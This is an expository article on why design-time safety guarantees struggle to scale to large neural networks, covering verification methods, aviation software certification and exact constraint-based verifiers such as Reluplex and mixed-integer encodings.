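# Why design-time safety guarantees do not scale to large neural networks

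## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A design-time guarantee is a claim about a system's behaviour that its makers establish before it is used. Engineers have long produced such guarantees for complex software, including safety-critical software. Neural networks are harder to guarantee. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. An engineer can predict almost nothing about what the network will do with a new image by reading its weights. Since about 2017, researchers have nevertheless found ways to prove properties of trained networks. It is less clear whether they can do this for networks as large as those that robots and driverless cars use to interpret camera images.

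The usual view is that design-time safety guarantees mostly do not scale to large neural networks. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) wrote in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that interest in "safety certification and convergence guarantees" at design time was growing, but that "most of the current methods do not scale to large deep neural networks" of the kind typical in robotic perception.

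They also described a difficulty unrelated to size. Developers usually split one collection of images into training and test sets, so both come from the same source, and they train the network as if every future input will belong to a category it already has. A field robot or a driverless car works in an open world, where it meets weather, places and objects missing from the collection. A faster proof method would ease the problem of scale but not this one, because a proof covers only the inputs that someone has described. Rahman and colleagues concluded that attention was moving to monitoring robots while they run, the subject of their survey.

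The sentence about scale does not specify the size of a "large" network (the paper's conclusion refers to millions of parameters), identify a method that fails, or include a measurement. It cites only one source for the whole field of design-time guarantees.

### The survey behind the claim

That source is *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), which covers 202 papers and which a journal published in revised form in 2020. The survey starts from certification as established industries practise it, where a manufacturer shows an authority, such as Europe's aviation safety agency, that a product meets a set of requirements before it goes into service. Many researchers also use "certification" for a mathematical proof about one network. "Certificate" is the safer word for such a proof, since no authority has accepted it.

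Verifying a network means trying to prove or disprove, by mathematics or exhaustive search, that it has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Huang and colleagues sort verification methods by the kind of guarantee each gives.

| Guarantee | What the method returns | How it typically works | Reach described in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | An exact yes or no | Encodes the network as constraints for a solver | Small networks, with medium-sized image classifiers in the special case of binary weights and activations |
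| One-sided | A lower or an upper bound on some quantity | Replaces the network's exact behaviour with a simpler set that contains it | Up to about 10,000 hidden neurons |
| Converging bounds | A lower and an upper bound that approach each other | Searches the space of inputs | Large image classifiers, at high cost or with few input values allowed to vary |
| Statistical | A probability that the property holds | Samples inputs and estimates | Large networks, with a margin of error in place of a proof |

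The same four appear elsewhere in the survey as Boolean, approximate, anytime approximate and statistical guarantees. "Anytime" means a user can stop the computation at any moment and still have valid bounds.

The 2021 sentence is blunter than its source. Huang and colleagues wrote that verification suffers from a scalability problem, but they also said that existing techniques either handle small networks or are approximate methods "with convergence guarantees on the bounds", and they presented the latter as a way to reach real systems. They described an unsolved trade-off in which constraint solvers could not handle the leading networks of the day, while methods that over-approximate could not give tight bounds on them. A method can therefore fail to scale by never finishing, or by finishing quickly with a bound too loose to settle anything.

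Size can also be measured in more than one way. Running time depends on the number of hidden neurons (those between the input and the output) for solvers that encode the whole network, and on how many input values may change for methods that search over altered inputs. The survey describes the problem as NP-complete on either measure, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Perception networks are large on both measures because they have many neurons and take in whole images.

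Researchers still make the claim. In a 2022 talk, *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, the survey's first author, Huang (2022), listed scalability first among the challenges for verification. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) says that verifying models that work on raw pixels, inside a loop of sensing and acting, "remains difficult to scale". Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, wrote that all existing verifiers remain practical only for relatively small networks, far smaller than the foundation models (very large networks trained on broad data) that now control some robots. Their remedy is to leave the large model unverified and pass its output through a small safety network, with two layers of 32 neurons each, that a verifier can analyse.

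These statements show that the opinion is current, but they are weak evidence that it is true. The two recent ones come from the opening pages of papers that propose a way around the problem, and those pages are not meant to measure the limit. Trials that run many tools on the same problems, such as those in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), provide better evidence.

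### Three meanings of "convergence guarantee"

Rahman and colleagues used the phrase "convergence guarantees" in their abstract and introduction without defining it. In their conclusion, they wrote "formal verification and safety guarantees" instead. Researchers use "convergence guarantees" in at least three ways.

In verification, convergence means that an upper and a lower bound on the same quantity move together, such as bounds on the size of the smallest change to a given image that alters a network's answer. Finding an altered image that gets a different answer gives an upper bound, because the smallest such change can be no larger than the one found. Proving that no change below a certain size alters the answer gives a lower bound. A method with a convergence guarantee will bring the two bounds together if it runs for long enough. The 2021 phrase probably meant this, since its wording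 is close to that of the survey it cites.

In the theory of training, the phrase refers to the process that sets the weights. This is usually stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on a few examples. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that these steps reach a minimum. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) contains a well-known theorem that gradient descent can find a global minimum, the lowest possible training error, in polynomial time. The theorem assumes that the training inputs are not degenerate and that the network is over-parameterised, with many more weights than it needs to fit its examples. The title of *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (2025) shows that this usage is still current. With this meaning, the complaint about scale would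 sound odd, because the 2018 theorem requires a large network.

To control engineers, a physical system such as a robot converges if it settles at a target state and stays there. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) defines the region of attraction of a system controlled by a neural network as the set of starting states from which it is certain to converge. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling as the system moves and reaches zero only at the target. The 2026 verification competition included a problem of this type involving a simulated four-rotor drone.

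The phrase "design-time safety guarantee" can describe a calculation about a finished network, the training that produced it, or the motion of a machine it controls. Each needs to be examined separately, because a result about one does not show whether the others scale.

### Networks and what they compute

A network consists of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function f. A layer therefore turns an input vector x into f(Wx + b), where W holds the weights and b the biases. The most common activation function in verification research is the ReLU, max(z, 0), which returns its input z if that is positive and zero otherwise. Networks of ReLUs are difficult to analyse because the ReLUs can switch on and off. As long as every ReLU stays in the same state,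 the whole network is a linear function and easy to analyse.

Even a tiny network can be hard to understand. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describe a network with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of its two inputs exactly, and then a second network of the same shape with less tidy weights. The second network returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. These results might suggest that it computes the maximum to within 0.05, but for 4 and 93 it returns 92.79, which is off by 0.21. More trials might reveal a larger error, but only a proof could establish how large the error can get.

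Perception networks do the same arithmetic on images, with far more neurons. A classifier returns one score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is its answer for the whole image. A detector locates and labels each object in a scene, while a segmentation network labels every pixel. Verification research has focused mainly on classifiers, although a driverless car depends heavily on detection and segmentation.

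### Specifications, robustness and the words for a verifier

A verifier needs a specification, which states precisely which inputs it covers and what the outputs must satisfy. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) expresses this as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. For every input that meets the precondition, the network's output must meet the postcondition. Many tools search for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. If a tool shows that none exists, it has proved that the network meets the specification.

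For perception the natural specification would be that the network says "dog" exactly when the picture shows a dog. Nobody knows how to write that down as mathematics, and Bollig remarks that if we could, we would probably not need the network. Researchers have therefore concentrated on a property that they can write down, local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if its answer stays the same for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε:

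for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x).

The number ε is the perturbation radius, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L∞ norm takes the largest change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ radius of 0.1 lets every pixel shift at once, each independently by up to a tenth of the full range. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. An adversarial example is an x′ within the radius that gets a different answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show one in which changing a single pixel of a dashboard photograph switches a network's answer from red traffic light to green, though they concede that the case is arguably artificial.

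A proof of local robustness covers only one image and its near neighbours. It does not show that the network's answer for that image is right, and it does not carry over to the next image from the camera.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property, whereas an incomplete verifier may return "unknown". Incomplete methods are generally faster, and an "unknown" gives no guarantee but does no harm. A false "proved" is dangerous, and it can come from a program whose algorithm is sound on paper. Huang and colleagues mention wrong results from one early solver that may have come from rounding in its arithmetic.

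The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. It gives a quick way to prove robustness. Suppose the winning label's score exceeds another label's by a margin m, and the difference between the two scores has Lipschitz constant L. Then no change to the input smaller than m/L can put the other label ahead. But m/L can be far smaller than the change actually needed, because the constant must hold for the worst direction at the worst point.

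Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness at a stated radius. Huang and colleagues cite a network for handwritten digits, trained by Wong and Kolter, with a proved error below 5.8 per cent against any change up to an L∞ radius of 0.1. Its certified accuracy was therefore above 94.2 per cent. This figure is an average over a fixed set of test images and includes no proof about any image outside that set.

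### A network small enough to check by hand

The methods are easiest to compare on a single example. The following network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which may take any value from −1 to 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The hidden layer is the same as the first layer of a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang. With x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.25, the hidden values are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 1. With x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 1, the sum inside the second ReLU is −1.5, so h₂ is zero and the output is 0.5.

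The specification to prove has the precondition that both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the postcondition that y < 2.5. A counterexample would be a pair of inputs in that range with an output of 2.5 or more. Testing pairs one at a time could refute the property but never prove it, because the range contains infinitely many pairs. Both hidden neurons are unstable, meaning that each can be either on or off within the range, because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can each take any value from −2 to 2. A verifier has to account for both states of each neuron, and the methods for doing so differ in how much computation they need and how tightly they bound y.

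## How complex software is certified before it is used

Regulators approve airliner software even though it can receive far more combinations of inputs than anyone could test. They base their approval on how the developers worked, on test results and, in some projects, on mathematical proofs. Aviation has one of the strictest versions of this system. Only some parts of this approach carry over to neural networks.

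### Levels set by the severity of failure

Certification starts from the harm a failure could do. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures into five classes and limits how probable each may be. A catastrophic failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Its average probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and no single fault may cause it. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from an overall goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute only a hundredth of that accident rate.

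The main standard for the software itself is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes it as ED-12C. Developers give each piece of software a level from A to E, according to the worst failure it could contribute to. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as one acceptable way to comply with the agency's rules, though not the only one. A developer who chooses it must meet every objective for the software's level and keep the evidence.

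| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Probability limit per flight hour | Objectives | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or an overwhelmed crew | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Every statement |
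| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | No requirement |

The probabilities apply to the aircraft's systems. Engineers can estimate them for parts that wear out, because they have records of how often such parts fail, but they do not calculate one for the software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the 10⁻⁹ requirement for civil aircraft excludes software faults. For software, the level determines how much work the developers must do, and regulators take that work as grounds for confidence.

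### From requirement to code to test

Much of the work of certification consists of tracing the links between requirements and code. Developers write high-level requirements for the software, refine them into low-level requirements, and write code from those. They record the links in both directions, so that a reviewer can find the code that implements any requirement and the reason any piece of code exists. They also derive the tests from the requirements, not the code.

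Developers check the requirements-based tests by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests reach. If the tests miss some code, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code serves no requirement and should not be there. The last case is a form of unintended function, meaning behaviour that nobody asked for.

The strictest measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires at level A. A decision is a true-or-false expression that controls what the program does next, and a condition is one of its basic parts. The tests must make every decision and condition come out both true and false, and show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own. They must also use every entry and exit point of the program.

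Suppose a program deploys the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Three tests achieve MC/DC for this decision:

| Test | Wheels on the ground | Lever pulled | Reversers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True |
| 2 | False | True | False |
| 3 | True | False | False |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the wheels, and tests 1 and 3 only in the lever, so together they show that each condition affects the decision. Weaker measures can miss a serious mistake. Test 1 alone reaches every statement, and adding a test with both conditions false covers both outcomes of the decision. But the program would pass those two tests even if the programmer had written "or" instead of "and". Test 2 would expose the error, because the reversers would deploy in flight. A decision with n conditions usually needs only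 n + 1 tests, while trying every combination would take 2ⁿ.

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers use mathematical proof to meet some objectives that would otherwise require review or testing. They need a description of the software with an exact mathematical meaning and a sound analysis method, and they must justify every assumption. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary, because a proof about code does not cover a faulty processor.

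Other industries have similar systems. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels. For equipment that works continuously, the lowest level corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and the highest to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has levels A to D. Engineers choose a level based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the vehicle. At level D, random hardware faults must cause fewer than about 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Neither standard gives a way to turn good software practice into a failure rate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what they could claim after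 following the practices for a given level.

### Why testing cannot reach the target

Running a finished program and counting its failures would take too long to show that it fails less than once per billion hours. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for N hours without failing is e^(−λN). When λ = 3/N, that chance is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, so testers who see no failure in N hours can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/N. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 34 years, and nobody could change the program during that time.

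Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental data set, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, a program handling ten inputs a second would need 23 fixes to bring its chance of failure on a ten-hour flight down to 10⁻⁹. The remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years on average, so extrapolation saves almost no testing time.

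The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. A few mediocre versions would make an excellent system if they failed independently, but experiments show that they do not, partly because an input that is difficult for one team tends to be difficult for the others. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that a reasonable observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without a failure should expect an even chance of a failure within the next t hours. Most of the confidence in a very reliable program must therefore come from somewhere else, such as the quality of the development process. They applied similar reasoning to the process. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, the expected chance of success on the next is (n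 + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance of missing the target. Nobody has good records of how often most methods have succeeded.

Certification therefore relies on process and proof because testing cannot provide enough evidence, although nobody has shown that process and proof are enough. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that people drew opposite conclusions from this. The two criticized DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, for replacing an unprovable target with a method that also fell short. Others argued that if nobody can show that software meets the 10⁻⁹ target, regulators are right to certify it without that evidence.

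They also suggested that avoiding, removing and ruling out bugs is evidence that a program may contain no faults at all, in which case it will never fail, however long it runs. These practices are not direct evidence for any particular failure rate above zero.

Cheaper computing now lets engineers simulate very long tests, which eases one part of the problem. More of the uncertainty is then about whether the simulator is accurate and whether each answer was judged correctly.

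### What proof has achieved

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but added that "the set of these problems is now empty". Proof has since given that level of assurance for some problems.

The largest early success was Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot and colleagues developed in Paris. It calculates ranges certain to contain every value a program's variables could take. In 2003 it proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. The analysis was automatic and took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer.

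Proving that a program does the right thing has taken much more work. CompCert, by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. The compiler and its proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, roughly three quarters of them proof. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to the hardware. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The work took about 20 person-years, including building tools, and 200,000 lines of proof, more than 20 for each line of code. The proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

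The developers of these programs had made them easier to analyse. The Airbus code avoided features such as recursion, and the seL4 team designed the kernel and its proof together. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* had argued that formal verification is practical only for systems whose designers plan for it.

Automatic tools have a harder time with code that nobody prepared for them. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the latest yearly competition between such tools. For each of the 36,402 problems in C, a tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory to determine whether a program had one of six properties, such as never misusing memory or always finishing. The overall winner, UAutomizer, solved 16,550 problems, or 45 per cent. CPAchecker solved more, 21,632, but came second because the scoring gives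 more points for proofs than for finding bugs and balances the categories. In the category drawn from real software, such as Linux device drivers, UAutomizer solved 1,920 of 4,394 problems.

The competition also provides a count of how often a "proved" property is false, which Littlewood and Strigini found missing in 2011. UAutomizer gave 11,686 correct and confirmed proofs and three wrong ones. Another tool, Goblint, gave 10,364 correct and confirmed proofs and no wrong ones. Both records are good, but even three errors matter in a method meant to give certainty, and the results come from test problems with known answers.

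Proof of conventional software is also hard to scale. Full proofs cover thousands of lines at great expense. Automatic proofs of simple properties cover far more, but only for suitable code. A claim that verification "does not scale" to large neural networks needs to be compared with this record.

### What a trained network breaks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988 / ER-022, 2021), the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE compared the current standards for software, hardware and whole systems with the way developers build trained models. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the report concluded that the traditional methods are not enough on their own. The joint committee behind the report summarised the gap in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on its draft standard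 for machine learning. People design conventional software for other people to understand, and they can trace its source code to requirements, but training produces a design that people cannot directly understand or trace to the system's purpose.

Tracing each requirement to the part of the software that implements it is the first step that fails for a neural network. In the small network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, no single weight implements the requirement that the output stay below 2.5. All six weights together determine whether the network meets it, and the same six would also have to meet every other requirement. A perception network has millions of weights, and its developers never decided what any of them was for. They chose the training images, so a reviewer can trace the network to its data, but the data only give examples of what someone wanted and don't state it as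 a requirement.

Coverage is a poor check on a neural network because the code hardly branches. An engineer would probably write the small network as a short loop that multiplies, adds, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The inputs −0.5 and 1 leave the first neuron on and switch the second off, so that one test reaches every statement and both outcomes of the decision about negative numbers. Since the decision has only one condition, the test also achieves MC/DC for it. Coverage would still be complete if training had produced a final weight of 100 instead of 1. A much larger network can use the same loop with more numbers. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise write that a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage of a neural network.

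One remedy is to measure coverage by neurons instead of lines of code. Huang and colleagues describe several such measures in their 2018 survey, including one modelled on MC/DC. These measures make full coverage harder to reach, but they do not restore its purpose, which was to let a reviewer ask which requirement an untested line of code serves. A reviewer cannot ask that about a neuron that stayed off. Testing every combination of neurons is also infeasible, because 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off.

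Third, reviewers lose the ability to find unintended functions by reading. A reviewer of ordinary code might notice a forgotten test mode because no requirement explains its lines. A neural network might learn to recognise trains partly by the rails beneath them. This unintended behaviour could matter when snow covers the track, but a reviewer cannot find it by reading the weights, because it is spread across many that also serve intended functions. Researchers have methods for investigating what networks have learned, but none gives the assurance of a line-by-line review in which every line has a stated purpose.

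Good development practice also cannot serve as evidence that a neural network is free of faults. A flight control program might contain none, but a perception network that mislabels one test image in a hundred certainly does not meet a requirement to label every image correctly, however carefully it was developed. Its developers have to argue for a particular failure rate, which brings back the testing calculations that relying on process was supposed to avoid.

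### The reply that a network is simple code

There is a good argument, however, that a trained network should be easier to certify than ordinary software. It is a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple functions. It has no pointers, unpredictable loops or hidden state (at least in the usual image classifier), so its meaning is much clearer than that of most C programs.

Part of certifying a neural network for an aircraft is checking that the installed network behaves like the one its developers trained. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this. It describes the model as a graph of exactly defined operations and specifies it at up to four levels of detail, from the pure mathematics, through the number format and the order of the operations, to how the hardware carries them out. The order matters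 because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. At the most detailed level, the trained and installed versions agree on every bit.

The installed copy of a model often doesn't need to match the trained model exactly. Suppose the trained model's prediction may be wrong by at most 5 units, and its largest error on the test data is 3. If the installed copy never differs from the trained model by more than 2 on those data, its error on them cannot exceed 5. Valot and colleagues derive similar margins for other common measures of error. On several industrial examples, they found that the installed models could keep the required properties even with less precise arithmetic.

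Because a network's code is simple, a verifier should also have little trouble with the usual automatic proofs, such as showing that the program always finishes and never reads outside an array. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a tiny change in a conventional program's input can cause an arbitrary jump in its output, so engineers cannot rely on safety margins as they do with bridges. ReLU networks are better in this respect because their scores change continuously, at a rate limited by the network's Lipschitz constant, although the highest-scoring label can still switch suddenly.

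But these results show only that the program runs properly and that the copy matches the trained network, not that the trained network is right. A network can finish on time, never misuse memory and match its trained version bit for bit, and still label a lorry as sky. Valot and colleagues take the correct answer for each input from labelled test data, and they call the function that the model should compute "unknown". The seL4 team could prove much more about their kernel because they had written down what it should do.

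Exact semantics are still needed to prove anything about a network's outputs, but they are most useful when engineers already have a precise account of the task. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Engineers can compare the network's answer with the algorithm's for any input they choose, but they have no equivalent algorithm for recognising a pedestrian.

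## Exact verification by solving constraints

Because a ReLU network does only simple arithmetic, a verifier can write the whole network as a set of equations. It then adds the precondition and the negation of the postcondition, and uses a solver to search for values that satisfy all of them. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property holds. Researchers call a query with a solution SAT, for satisfiable, and one without a solution UNSAT.

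In the small network with two inputs, the property to prove was that y stays below 2.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If z₁ and z₂ stand for the sums that enter the two ReLUs, the constraints are:

−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

y ≥ 2.5

All of these are linear except the two ReLUs. Linear constraints alone are easy, since linear programming solves them in polynomial time. A ReLU also becomes linear once the verifier fixes its state. If it is on, then z ≥ 0 and h = z. If it is off, then z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Two ReLUs give four cases, each of them a small linear program:

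| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs in this case | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Off | On | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Off | Off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover every allowed input, and y is at most 2 in each, so the property y < 2.5 holds. The method is exact, so it would also prove y < 2.001, and it would refute y < 2 by finding the counterexample where both inputs are 1.

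Neurons that stay on or stay off over the whole input range add no cases. The remaining k neurons, called unstable, create up to 2ᵏ cases, or about a million for 20 neurons. An exact verifier is practical only if it can avoid examining most of these cases.

### Reluplex and the postponed choice

One family of exact verifiers uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines a solver for logical choices with a solver for arithmetic. The logic solver can treat each ReLU as either on or off and go through the combinations, but this works only for very small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that puts off choosing between on and off for as long as possible.

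Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts with values that violate some constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out, and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the ReLU would produce for that input. It first repairs variables outside their permitted ranges, then ReLUs whose two variables do not match. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times.

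Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which returns x when x is between 0 and 1. They ask whether any input in that range gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero.

1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two ReLUs, so Reluplex raises the value coming out of the first ReLU to 0.5.
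3. The first ReLU now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out, so Reluplex raises the value going in to 0.5. This makes x equal to 0.5.
4. The second ReLU now has −0.5 going in and 0 coming out, which is correct.

Every constraint holds, and Reluplex has found a solution without splitting either ReLU.

Proving that no solution exists usually requires splits, but two techniques reduce their number. The first uses each split to narrow the possible ranges of other variables, which can leave other ReLUs with only one possible state. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. The second traces each contradiction to the split that led to it. If Reluplex is eight splits deep and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once.

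Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would usually be at least ten times slower. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputes its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Rounding errors still affect newer tools. The organisers of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* rerun the network on every counterexample that a tool submits. If the output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool gets its points, but the organisers do not count the counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof.

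Researchers are still improving Marabou, the verifier that succeeded Reluplex. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) modified it to reuse work between related queries. Finding the largest radius at which a network is robust, for example, requires trying many radii around the same input. If a combination of on and off neurons cannot produce a counterexample within a radius of 0.1, it cannot produce one within 0.05 either. Marabou now records such combinations and skips them later, which makes it up to 1.9 times as fast.

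### The mixed-integer encoding

Another way to encode the problem is mixed-integer programming, in which the constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Good commercial solvers already existed, because industry uses them for tasks such as scheduling. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) showed how to make these solvers much faster on neural networks.

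Suppose the sum z that enters a ReLU can be as low as l, which is negative, and as high as u, which is positive. The encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and replaces h = ReLU(z) with four linear constraints:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a is 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z. Since h ≥ z also holds, h must equal z and the ReLU is on. When a is 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be zero and the ReLU is off. In each case the other upper limit is too loose to matter. Both neurons in the small example have l = −2 and u = 2, so its encoding needs two variables like a, one for each neuron.

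These are known as big-M constraints, after the large constant M that switches a constraint off. Any large enough constant is correct, but a tight one lets the solver finish much faster. The solver begins by letting a take fractional values, and a needlessly large constant admits many fractional solutions that match no real behaviour of the network. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the verifier built by Tjeng and colleagues averaged 3.5 seconds per image with separate limits l and u for each neuron. When they replaced both limits with the larger of the two, the average rose to 77 minutes.

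Finding good limits also takes time, so the verifier starts with a quick, rough method and uses a slower one only for neurons whose state is still in doubt. A neuron that turns out to be stable needs no whole-number variable. Results for four networks that classify digits show that the stability of the neurons matters more than the size of the network. In each case, the verifier allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1.

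| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, trained to make proofs easy | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds |
| Same design, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds |
| Larger convolutional network, trained to make proofs easy | 48,064 | 312 | 46 seconds |
| One hidden layer, trained to suit a different proof method | 500 | 298 | 312 seconds |

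The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long to verify as the one with 48,064, although they had similar numbers of unstable neurons. One likely reason is that quickly computed bounds on the scores ruled out about seven of the nine wrong labels for the larger network, but none for the smaller one.

Exact verification can also determine a network's true error rate under attack. Wong and Kolter's digit classifier had a proved error limit of 5.82 per cent, and under a strong attack it had misclassified 4.11 per cent of the test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Tjeng and colleagues found that the true figure was 4.38 per cent, so the attack had missed some adversarial examples and the proved limit was higher than necessary. Checking the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

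Their largest network, a classifier of small colour photographs, had 107,496 ReLUs, and the verifier ran out of time on only 0.31 per cent of the images. But the network was of no practical use because it mislabelled 73 per cent of the unaltered test photographs, so this result does not show that exact methods could verify useful networks of that size.

### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if someone with the right evidence can quickly check a "yes" answer. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

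The proof shows that a fast verifier could also quickly solve 3-SAT, a logic problem known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three parts. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The proof turns any such formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

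A small piece of network, or gadget, evaluates each clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of its three parts, the gadget computes

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three parts are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and c is 0. If at least one part is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and c is 1. The network represents "not C" as 1 minus the value of C. It then adds up the results for all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

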